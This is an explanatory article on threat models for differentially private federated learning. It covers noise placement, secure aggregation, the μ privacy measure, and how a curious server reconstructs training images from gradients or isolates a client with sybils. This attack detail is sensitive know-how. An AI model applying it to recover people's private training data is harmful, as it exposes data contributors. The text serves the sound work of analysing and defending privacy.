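# Threat models for differentially private federated learning: compromised servers, intercepted updates and attackers who know the model

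## How federated learning with added noise works, and what a threat model states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dates the method to around 2016 and describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google uses its system to train the models that suggest the next word on Gboard, its mobile keyboard.

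Keeping the data in place does not by itself keep them private. Each update depends on the data used to compute it, so an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from it (gradient inversion). The finished model also leaks information, because it usually fits its training examples better than other examples. An attacker can use that gap to infer whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). The standard remedy is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one contributor.

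That limit applies to the output after noise is added, but some attackers see more than that output. A privacy claim about a federated system therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they can see, do and know.

### One training round

A round starts when the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers θₜ, to K clients. The clients' next step depends on the algorithm, and *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ones.

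In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes the gradient on one batch of its examples. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that increases the model's error fastest. The client sends the gradient to the server, which moves the model a small step in the opposite direction.

Under FedAvg (federated averaging), each client trains for longer before it reports back. With N examples, batches of size B and E passes over the data, it takes E·N/B steps. A phone with 600 examples, batches of 20 and five passes takes 150 steps and ends with its own model θ_c. It then sends the difference Δ_c = θₜ − θ_c, and the server subtracts the average difference from the old model:

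θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (1/K) · Σ Δ_c

If clients hold different amounts of data, the server weights the average by how much each client holds. It then sends out θₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. FedAvg needs far fewer messages for the same amount of training.

In this basic version, the server receives each client's update separately. Each participating client receives a series of intermediate models but no other client's update. An outsider who downloads the result sees only the final model.

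### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with noise in it, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one contributor. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output would have the same distribution with or without the contributor, so nothing could be learned from it. With ε = 1, one person's presence can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and practitioners often set it to 10⁻⁵ or lower.

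The inequality holds regardless of what the attacker already knows. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* that this includes other datasets about the same people. The bound limits how much more the output can reveal because one contributor took part. It does not stop anyone from learning general facts, such as that smokers run higher health risks, and applying them to a smoker who never took part.

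The protection a guarantee gives depends on what "one contributor" means. In the narrow reading, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *event-level privacy*, neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. A training run with that guarantee hides whether one particular message was in the data, but gives much weaker protection against revealing that the person who wrote it contributed thousands of others. Systems that train on phones usually protect everything on one device, which comes close to protecting one person. Among hospitals, the same choice would hide whether a whole hospital took part, but a patient is normally better served by a guarantee that covers all of that patient's records.

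### Clipping, noise and the number μ

Noise can only hide a contribution of limited size, so clipping comes before it. The clipping norm C sets a maximum length. A contribution v that is longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is:

clip(v) = v · min(1, C/‖v‖)

The choice of v determines how much data the privacy guarantee protects. The guarantee covers one record if each client clips each example's gradient separately during local training, and all of the client's data if the system clips the client's whole update.

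The Gaussian mechanism then adds normally distributed noise to the sum of the clipped contributions, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. Dividing by K reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the average to σC/K, so a round with many clients can use strong noise with little loss of accuracy. Either the server adds the noise after summing, or the clients add it before sending their updates. This choice determines which attackers the noise can protect against.

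In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) use a single number, μ, to measure how much protection a given σ provides. This number is the largest change that one contribution can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Adding or removing one clipped contribution changes the sum by at most C, so one noisy release has μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ. Some analyses instead consider replacing one contribution with another, which can change the sum by up to 2C and so doubles μ. Two systems with the same σ may therefore report different guarantees only because they define neighbouring datasets differently.

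The meaning of μ comes from a test. Suppose an attacker knows every other contribution, and knows exactly what Alice would have sent, and wants to decide whether she took part. Since the noise is equally strong in all directions, only the component along Alice's contribution carries any information. After rescaling, the attacker holds one number. If Alice was absent it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and if she was present, at worst, the mean is μ. The best strategy is to pick a threshold and accuse Alice of taking part whenever the number exceeds it. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations and fewer correct ones. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the trade-off is

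true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Take a false-positive rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Adding μ = 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.092. So the attacker catches at most 9.2% of the people who did take part, where blind guessing would catch 1%. No cleverer test does better. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, tabulate the bound and the matching privacy budgets:

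| μ | Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.2% | 76.4% |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically no privacy, since an attacker at μ = 3 can hold both kinds of error to about 7%. Even μ = 1 calls for some caution. An attacker who tests 1,000 participants and 1,000 non-participants could correctly accuse up to 92 participants while falsely accusing 10 non-participants, so about nine in ten accusations would be right even though most participants would stay hidden.

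In practice, μ is more useful than ε for thinking about attackers, because a single pair (ε, δ) is compatible with many different trade-offs, including very bad ones. Gomez and colleagues analyse an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone guarantees only that an attack's true-positive rate is at most 99.95% at a 10% false-positive rate. The full analysis of the same training run gives μ = 1.57, which lowers the limit to 61%. Values of ε also can't be compared directly when δ differs. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

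A privacy guarantee for one record is weaker for a person who has several records in the training set. Dong and colleagues prove that a mechanism with parameter μ for one record has parameter kμ for a group of k records. At μ = 0.1, a single record is very well hidden, but someone with 20 such records has a guarantee of only μ = 2.

### Many rounds, and what happens afterwards

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and each release gives the attacker another noisy look at the same data. For Gaussian noise the losses combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Releases with parameters μ₁, …, μₙ have a joint parameter of

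μ = √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²)

This remains true when each round depends on the results of earlier ones, as in federated learning. A client that takes part in 100 rounds with σ = 10 has μ = 0.1 for each round and μ = 1 overall. With σ = 1, the overall μ would be 10, which gives almost no protection.

Random sampling can lower μ considerably. The image classifier in the example above trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4. If every image had taken part in every step, the formula would give μ = √2000/9.4, or about 4.8. Instead, each step used a random sample of roughly a third of the images, and because the attacker could not tell which, μ was only 1.57. This reduction does not hold against an attacker who knows who took part in each round, such as a server that selects the participants.

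In practice, a server also cannot draw a truly random sample of phones, because they train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Google turned to DP-FTRL, a family of algorithms that does not need such sampling and has the server keep track of its noise from round to round. Daly and colleagues report more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Those figures hold only if the server adds the noise honestly.

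Further computation on a noisy output does not weaken the guarantee. An attacker can average the output, train a neural network on it or compare it with leaked databases years later, and the true-positive rate stays under the same curve. The guarantee therefore applies even to attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the theorem covers only computation on the noisy output, so it does not apply if the attacker also holds a copy of the update from before the noise was added.

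### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model for a federated system should state the attacker's goal, position, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Position is worth stating separately in federated learning because the server, the clients and outsiders receive very different messages.

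The attacker's goal may be to reconstruct someone's photograph, to establish that a record was in the training data, or to corrupt the model. The attacker's powers are what they can do besides observe. The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box, where they can only submit inputs and read the outputs, to white-box. The NIST taxonomy includes the training data in white-box knowledge, but for privacy attacks the term usually means knowledge of the architecture, parameters and training settings, because the training data are what the attacker is after.

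Five types of attacker recur in this literature. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives. Daly and colleagues define this attacker as an intruder who can store and analyse all the data that reach the server but cannot deploy new code on it. A malicious server departs from honest operation, most often by altering the model. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the active server, unlike the passive one, may change the weights and biases before it sends the model out.

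A network attacker has access to the connection between client and server. Many papers rule out this attacker by assumption. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that encrypted connections (TLS, the protocol behind secure websites) keep eavesdroppers out. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) instead allows an eavesdropper on some of the links, but never on all of them at once.

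The holder of the finished model gets access only after training and sees the least, either the released parameters or only the answers to queries. The other clients fall in between, since they see the model change from round to round. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the other clients are the only threat and that the server is fully trusted.

These names are too loose to replace the four parts, because an "honest" server can have more power over the model's architecture than a "malicious" one. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes its server as honest-but-curious, yet that server prescribes the architecture, including trainable components that make clients' data easier to recover. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* (2026) can change the model's parameters but not its architecture, and it knows nothing about the data except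 the range of the input values.

A recent experiment with differential privacy illustrates the four parts. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, Bertoli (2026) attacked models from a 2025 NIST red-team exercise in which four clients trained on soybean genomes to predict seed-coat colour.

- Goal: to decide whether a given plant's record was in a particular client's training data.
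- Position: the central server, in league with one of the four clients.
- Powers: to query each client's trained model with any input and read the predicted probabilities. The attacker does not tamper with training.
- Knowledge: the optimiser, learning rate and privacy settings; between 43 and 178 outside records for each client, some of them possible members and the rest certain non-members; and the true membership of the colluding client's records. The attacker does not use gradients or model parameters.

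The clients added noise during local training, after clipping each example's gradient at 2.0, so the privacy protection applied to individual records. The exercise compared no noise with ε = 200 and ε = 10, both at δ = 10⁻⁵. Bertoli trained seven simple attack models on the query results and fed their outputs, along with the target model's loss on each record, into a final classifier. This attack ranked first without noise and at ε = 200, where the performance of a standard attack that relies on a single signal dropped sharply.

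Leakage at ε = 200 is consistent with the theory, because the factor e²⁰⁰ is roughly 7 followed by 86 zeros and the guarantee therefore excludes practically nothing. Any protection the noise gave had been observed only against particular attacks. At ε = 10 the guarantee does limit an attacker. There μ is about 2, which caps the true-positive rate at roughly 37% when the false-positive rate is 1%.

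Bertoli calls this threat model a realistic worst case. That seems right for the collusion but doubtful for the black-box queries, because a server that receives trained models from its clients can ordinarily open them and read the weights. The black-box limit reflects the exercise more than the server's position. The final classifier learned to recognize members from the colluding client's records. For the other three clients, the attacker could be certain only of some non-members. Without the collusion listed under "knowledge", the attacker would have had no confirmed members to train on.

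## Where the noise is added and which attackers it covers

The guarantee covers only data that already carry noise, so it does not protect against an attacker who can obtain an update before the noise is added. Federated systems add noise at one of three places. With central noise, the server adds it after summing the updates. With local noise, each client adds enough to protect its own update before sending it. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share, and only the combined shares of many clients give the intended protection.

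NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post by Joseph Near and David Darais, describes the choice of where to add noise as the position of a "privacy barrier". People beyond the barrier see only noisy data, so clients only have to trust the people on their own side of it. In the formulas below, M is the number of clients in a round, which the previous section called K.

### Central noise

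Each client sends its clipped update to the server, which sums all M updates and adds one noise vector with variance σ²C² in every coordinate. Because this single noise vector protects every client, central noise reduces accuracy the least.

Adding noise only after updates reach the server gives clients no protection from the server, which receives every update as the client computed it. An intruder or employee with access to the server's memory sees the same updates.

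Central noise therefore requires a trustworthy server. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) states this assumption and names two kinds of privacy attacker: outside auditors who analyse the deployed model, and participating clients who watch the model change from round to round. Central noise covers both, since they see the model only after the noise is added.

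If a dishonest server reads the raw updates but still adds the noise, the clients lose their privacy from the server, but the limit on what outsiders can learn still holds. If the server leaves out the noise, that limit disappears for everyone who receives the model. Clients cannot easily tell from the model they get back whether the server added the noise.

### Local noise

With local noise, the client clips its update and then adds noise to it before anything leaves the device. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, give the distribution for each coordinate as

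noise per client ~ N(0, σ²C²)

Each client adds as much noise to its own update as a central server would add once for all clients. The server receives only noisy updates, and so does anyone who breaks into it. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, an entry in a registry of differential privacy deployments, adds that the protection also holds if someone intercepts the data in transit. According to NIST's post, Google chose local noise for its RAPPOR system, and Apple for its own data collection, because hackers would find only noisy data on the server.

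When each client adds independent noise, the variances add, so the noise in the sum of M updates has variance Mσ²C² and standard deviation √M·σC. That is √M times the standard deviation with central noise, σC, which makes the signal harder to detect. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a review of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, mentions a Google telemetry system with local noise that failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports. The NIST post reports that Apple's emoji statistics are useful only for the most popular emojis.

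How much a single noisy update reveals to the server depends on which two possibilities are being compared. For distinguishing whether Alice's message contains her update or only noise, μ is 1/σ, as for an outsider under central noise. But Capano and colleagues point out that the usual definition of local differential privacy is stricter, because it requires any two possible inputs to be hard to tell apart. That doubles μ, as replacing one contribution with another does.

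The same noise also gives two privacy figures, depending on what the observer sees. Someone who sees only the sum faces √M times as much noise as the server does, so their μ is smaller by that factor. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) warns that this can shift a reported budget by an order of magnitude even if the algorithm and the noise are identical. A published ε for a federated system is therefore hard to interpret unless the publication specifies whether it refers to single messages or to the released models.

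### How secure aggregation hides a single update

To train the model, the server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals only that sum to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version for phones with intermittent connections.

Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called the mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose there are three clients, Alice, Ben and Chen, whose updates are the single numbers 12, 30 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 99 is followed by 0. Alice and Ben agree on the mask 64, Alice and Chen on 41, and Ben and Chen on 90.

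| Client | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 + 64 + 41 = 117 | 17 |
| Ben | 30 − 64 + 90 = 56 | 56 |
| Chen | 7 − 41 − 90 = −124 | 76 |

The server adds 17, 56 and 76 to get 149, and keeps the last two digits, 49. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and 49 is also the sum of the unmasked values 12, 30 and 7.

The server learns nothing about Alice's 12 from her message of 17. If she had held 13 and Ben 29, and their shared mask had been 63, the server would have received the same three messages. Since each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, every combination of inputs that sums to 49 is equally likely to produce these messages. A real update has millions of coordinates, and each one gets its own mask. To avoid sending such long masks to each other, each pair of clients uses a key exchange to agree on a short secret,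 which both expand into the same long string of pseudorandom numbers.

If a phone loses its connection before sending its message, the masks don't cancel. If Chen drops out, for example, the server is left with Alice's and Ben's numbers plus the masks 41 and 90. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each client split its secret into shares in advance and give one to every other client. If enough clients stay connected, the server can use their shares to rebuild Chen's masks and remove them.

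This repair is unsafe if Chen's message was only late, because the server would then hold both the message and the masks that hide it. So each client also adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that one too. The other clients will release shares of a client's pairwise secret if it dropped out, or of its private mask if it stayed, but never both. The protocol is safe against an honest-but-curious server if recovering a secret takes the shares of more than half the clients. That threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients.

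The extra traffic is modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, masking makes each client send 1.73 times as much data. The work of agreeing on and repairing masks grows faster, because every client pairs with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the common remedy, a variant called SecAgg+ in which each client shares masks with only a limited number of neighbours. This reduces the growth of the server's total work from N² to roughly N log N, where N is the number of clients.

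The sum needs its own noise because it can reveal private information even when the individual updates are hidden. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model with one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, where a non-zero entry in an update reveals that the user typed that word. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that at least one client in the round typed it. This reveals little if the word is common, but a rare surname could still point to one person. Masks also don't protect a participant's input if all the others give theirs to the server. If Ben and Chen do this, the server can subtract their total of 37 from 49 to get Alice's 12.

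### Distributed noise

Distributed noise puts that noise into the sum without asking the server to add it. Each client clips its update, adds a small amount of noise, applies its masks and sends the result. The server sees only the sum, and the sum contains everybody's noise. In the formula that Boenisch and colleagues use, the noise that each client adds has the distribution

noise per client ~ N(0, σ²C²/(M−1))

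Only the client sees its update before adding noise. The server must not see the update with only that client's share of noise, because that share is too small to protect it. Each client can add less noise than local noise would require because the other clients' noise also helps protect its update. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the result as a strong central guarantee that holds even against an honest-but-curious server.

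The divisor is M−1 because every client knows its own noise. If Ben wants to learn about Alice from the published sum, he can subtract his own share of the noise, but the noise from the other M−1 clients still has a total variance of σ²C². *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to three servers that jointly compute the sum. Each contributes a variance of ½σ²C², so a server that removes its own contribution still faces the full σ²C². *DP-Hype* (2025) divides by the full number of clients, M, which is enough against the attacker it assumes, who is on the server side and has no noise share to subtract. The difference is negligible with a hundred clients, but with only three hospitals, μ would be about 22% higher than intended against a curious hospital that subtracted its own share.

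Truex, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, let the designer decide how many participants to distrust. Their system replaces the masks with encryption that only a group of clients can undo together. Each client adds noise with variance σ²C²/(t−1), where t is the smallest number of clients assumed not to collude. This is the formula above when t = M, and when t = 2 the divisor is 1, so every client adds the full local amount. The designer's estimate of how many clients might be hostile therefore determines where the system falls between local noise and nearly central noise.

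Masks work on whole numbers that wrap around, while Gaussian noise can take any real value. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), clients therefore round their updates to a grid and add whole-number noise. The sum of several such draws does not follow quite the same distribution as a single draw, but the paper proves that the difference is extremely small for the settings that matter.

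### One round with a hundred clients

The table compares one round of training under the three placements, with M = 100, C = 1 and σ = 1. The noise figures are standard deviations in each coordinate.

| | Central | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that each client adds | 0 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Noise in the sum | 1 | 10 | about 1 |
| Noise in the average | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 0.01 |
| μ for someone who sees only the noisy sum | 1 | 0.1 | about 1 |
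| μ for someone who sees Alice's update on its own | no limit | 1 | about 10 |

Under central noise, a server that reads the raw updates sees them before any noise is added, so σ has no effect on what it sees. Raising σ from 1 to 100 would ruin the model without hiding the updates from that server.

Local noise gives μ = 1 against the server, but the sum carries noise of 10 where central noise would put 1, so the average is also ten times as noisy. Matching the average that central noise gives with 100 clients would take 10,000 clients with local noise. Google can find that many phones for a round, but a consortium of hospitals can't find that many members.

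Distributed noise gives a model about as accurate as central noise does, as long as the server sees only the sum. Each client adds noise with variance 1/99, a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a server isolates Alice's update, for instance by filling the rest of the round with sybils that add no noise, only her own noise protects her, and μ is about 10. With a threshold halfway between the two possibilities, such a server would be wrong about once in three million tries, whichever possibility is true. One such round is enough to leave Alice with far less protection than the published μ of 1.

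Between those extremes, the protection weakens gradually. If k of the other clients pass their noise to the attacker or never add any, the noise of 100 − k clients remains and μ = √(99/(100 − k)). With 50 such clients μ is 1.4, and with 90 it is 3.1, which Dong and colleagues would class as basically no privacy. A minority of colluders therefore does fairly little damage, and the main danger is an attacker who controls nearly the whole round. A system can be designed in advance to withstand collusion, but tolerating many colluders requires much more noise. The noise in the sum rises from 1 to 1.4 if the system assumes only 50 non-colluding clients, and to 3.2 if it assumes only 11.

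Honest clients can cause the same loss by dropping out, because their noise is then missing from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to work even if up to a third of the clients drop out. If 33 of the 100 clients do so, the protocol still adds the remaining updates correctly, but the noise in the sum falls to 0.82 and μ rises to 1.2. A careful designer would therefore base the divisor on the smallest number of clients with which a round may finish.

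The table also covers only a single round, which makes distributed noise look better than it would over many rounds. Over many rounds, the best central methods gain accuracy either by sampling clients at random or by coordinating the noise from one round to the next, as DP-FTRL does for Gboard. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidential Federated Computations* that both are hard when the noise comes from clients that hold no memory of earlier rounds and must not reveal who took part. Substantial gaps therefore remain between the guarantees that a trusted server can offer and those available through secure aggregation. This is one reason Google has turned to trusted hardware, which lets a server add central noise and prove to clients that it did.

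### Naming the trusted parties

The US guidance on judging differential privacy claims is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March 2025. The public draft of December 2023 (NIST, 2023) defines a trusted party as one that will keep sensitive data safe and not reveal it to others. It sorts deployments by their trust in three parties: the data subjects, the curator who aggregates the data, and the consumers who receive the results. In federated learning, the curator is the server and the consumers are whoever receives the model.

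All the models in the draft treat consumers as untrusted and data subjects as trusted. They differ on the curator, who is trusted in the central model but not in the local model. The curator is also untrusted in secure computation, the draft's category for systems that compute noisy results under cryptographic protection. According to the draft, this category requires further assumptions that depend on the system. For distributed noise, one of them is that every round has enough honest clients.

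The draft treats data subjects as trusted because they have no reason to harm their own privacy. This assumption makes sense for a survey, where each person only submits an answer, but it fits federated learning less well because clients also receive every intermediate model. They are therefore consumers as well as data subjects, and they may well be curious about one another. With distributed noise, Alice's privacy also depends on whether Ben added his share.

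NIST's main warning is that the trust assumptions must hold in the real world, and that if any one of them fails, the guarantee is "meaningless". That is right for a client facing a dishonest server under central noise, but too strong as a general rule. Under distributed noise, a few colluding clients raise μ by a calculable amount. A central server that looks at clients' updates but still adds the noise protects them from everyone else. The NIST draft also acknowledges that a central guarantee may be better than none for people who do not fully trust the curator.

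The placement of the noise doesn't show which attacker a method is designed to stop. LaDP-FL, the method that Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, adds noise on the client before the update leaves. Designers normally do this when they distrust the server, but, as mentioned earlier, this paper's threat model fully trusts it. The attackers are the other clients, who try to reconstruct people's images from the shared model using two neural networks, one that generates images and one that judges them. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* also trusts the server and counts curious clients among its attackers, but it uses central noise.

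If the server is trustworthy, central noise is the better choice. In the round with a hundred clients, it achieves μ = 1 against curious clients with a tenth of the noise that local noise would add to the sum. Li and colleagues report accuracy 25.18% and 6.1% higher on average than two recent local-noise methods under the same privacy budget, but their threat model trusts the server, so they should compare their method with a server that adds the noise once. Elsewhere they say that local noise prevents the server from analysing the clients' models. That would justify the extra noise only if the server were a possible attacker, which their threat model rules out.

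The details of the method also make this second claim doubtful. LaDP-FL measures the weights in each layer of the client's network and adds noise only to layers whose weights are large enough to matter for accuracy. The remaining layers go to the server without noise, so a curious server could read them exactly as the client computed them.

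## A server that follows the protocol and analyses what it receives

With central noise, the server receives every update exactly as the client computed it, so the client's privacy from that server depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the client's data from an update. Researchers have recovered close copies of training images from some updates and nothing recognisable from others, depending on the neural network and the batch size.

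### Operators, insiders and intruders

An honest-but-curious server may be the organisation that runs the training, one of its employees, or an outsider who has broken in. The operator can keep every update from every round and knows which client sent it. An employee may be able to read only the logs or the memory of one machine. An intruder can read whatever the server has stored and whatever passes through it while the access lasts. Any of them can copy an update and analyse it years later.

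A flaw in NVIDIA FLARE, a software toolkit for federated learning, is a recent example of how an intruder could get in. NVIDIA (2026) published it on 28 April as CVE-2026-24178, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It affects user management and login in the toolkit's dashboard in all versions before 2.7.2. The dashboard controlled access using an identifier that visitors could change, so an attacker could bypass the check over the network without an account. The entry listed no known exploitation as of 29 April.

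How much an intruder could learn this way depends on what the dashboard can reach in a given installation. But NVIDIA lists running code and reading or tampering with data among the possible consequences. Daly and colleagues' definition of an honest-but-curious server excludes anyone who can deploy new code. A threat model that covers only honest-but-curious servers therefore assumes that intruders get only read access.

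### How an update reveals its inputs

In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs and adds a constant, the bias. For neuron j with inputs x₁, …, xₙ,

a_j = Σ W_jk · x_k + b_j

Let L be the model's error and δ_j the rate at which L changes as a_j rises. Increasing the weight W_jk slightly changes a_j by x_k times that amount, while increasing the bias changes a_j by the same amount. The two gradients are therefore

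∂L/∂W_jk = δ_j · x_k  and  ∂L/∂b_j = δ_j

The server receives both, and dividing one by the other cancels δ_j:

x_k = (∂L/∂W_jk) / (∂L/∂b_j)

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and δ_j is −0.3. The client sends a bias gradient of −0.3 and weight gradients of −0.06, −0.27 and −0.15. The server recovers the pixels by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient, without knowing anything about the image beforehand. This works for any neuron with a non-zero δ_j. If the layer is the first in the network, its inputs are the training data. From a later layer, the server recovers only the features that earlier layers computed, and it still has to work back from those to the image.

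Clients usually compute a gradient on a batch of examples. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the division then returns a blend of the examples, with weights that add up to 1. If δ_j is −0.3 for one image and −0.1 for another, the blend is 75% the first image and 25% the second. Many networks use ReLU, which sets a neuron's negative outputs to zero, and a neuron that is switched off for an image contributes no gradient for it. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that if only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that image exactly.

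Blends are not safe either, because each neuron mixes the same images in different proportions. A layer with 512 neurons can supply hundreds of different blends of 32 images, which greatly narrows what the images can be. Bouros and Liavas used these differences to recover batches of 128 small photographs from a network with three fully connected layers. Their average error was 0.09 on LPIPS, a scale of visual difference on which 0 means identical, while two older attacks scored 0.27 and 0.41. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, and overestimating it often improved the results.

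### The same division after clipping and noise

A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 input values. Suppose a client computes a gradient on one such image and clips it to C = 1, and a single neuron holds the whole gradient, which is the best case for this attack. The squares of the gradient's values add up to at most 1, so the root mean square of the weight gradients is at most 1/√3072, or about 0.018. If every pixel has brightness 0.5, each weight gradient is 0.018, the bias gradient is 0.036, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient correctly gives 0.5.

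Local noise with σ = 1 adds to each of these values a random number whose standard deviation is about 55 times the signal. The server would be dividing one practically random number by another, so it would not recover a picture.

With noise of 0.01, the signal is larger than the noise. Each recovered pixel has an error of about 0.28 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the image is very grainy. But averaging blocks of 16 neighbouring pixels reduces the error to 0.07, so large shapes would be visible. The error in the bias gradient matters less because it only makes the whole image lighter or darker. Noise this weak can occur in a well-designed system. With distributed noise and σ = 1, each client in a round of 10,000 adds noise of 0.01, and secure aggregation hides its individual update.

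In a real network, the gradient is spread over many neurons and layers, so each value carries a weaker signal, but an attacker can recover some of that signal by combining values from several neurons.

Preventing membership inference takes much more noise than preventing reconstruction. Even when the noise hides an image, an attacker who already has a candidate image can compute the gradient it would produce and add up the evidence across all 3,072 values to test whether it was in the training data. Along the direction of that gradient, the signal has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. This is the case μ = 1, in which the attacker can correctly identify 9.2% of participants at a false-positive rate of 1%.

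### Searching for data that explain the update

Most image networks do not start with a fully connected layer, so the attacker has to search. The server knows the model it sent out and can compute the gradient that any candidate image would produce. It starts from random pixels, compares their gradient with the client's, adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. A common version of the search minimises

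1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · R(x)

Here g* is the client's gradient and g(x) is the candidate's. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. R(x) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Attackers can often work out the labels beforehand from the last layer's gradient.

Guo and colleagues tested this attack on 64 images from each of several datasets, mostly with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A score of 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the brightness range, and 26 dB to 5%. A uniformly grey picture scores roughly 12 dB when compared with a typical photograph. Larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and further training of the model all made the images harder to recover.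 Images with the same label were especially hard to separate. In batches of four, the score fell from 22 dB when all the labels differed to 14 dB when they were all the same.

Guo and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size. Their proof assumes that the function the attacker minimises has only one minimum. This assumption does not hold for deep networks, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

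Local training also makes the search harder, because under FedAvg the update adds up many steps, and the client computes each one on an intermediate model that the server never sees. To test a candidate, the server has to simulate the client's whole training run. On small images with 100 possible labels, a server that knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes scored between 11.5 and 15.2 dB. A server that treated the update as a single gradient scored at most 11.6 dB, no better than a plain grey image.

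These results also show that a larger batch does not always help the client. With one pass over the data, the informed server scored 14.5 dB when the client used batches of 16, but only 12.0 dB with batches of one. A likely reason is that smaller batches mean more steps to simulate.

Secure aggregation without noise has much the same effect as a larger batch. If each client computes one gradient, the sum from four clients with one image each is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a single batch of four. Experiments in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* fit this closely. Four clients with one image each gave an SSIM (a similarity score on which 1 means identical) of 0.59, and a single client with four images gave 0.63. With 16 images in total, both arrangements gave about 0.25.

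Aggregation also hides which client an image came from, and with hundreds of clients it would probably defeat the search attack on most networks. But aggregation alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because the attack that recovered batches of 128 photographs should work about as well on the summed updates from 128 clients with one photograph each.

### How feasible the attack is in practice

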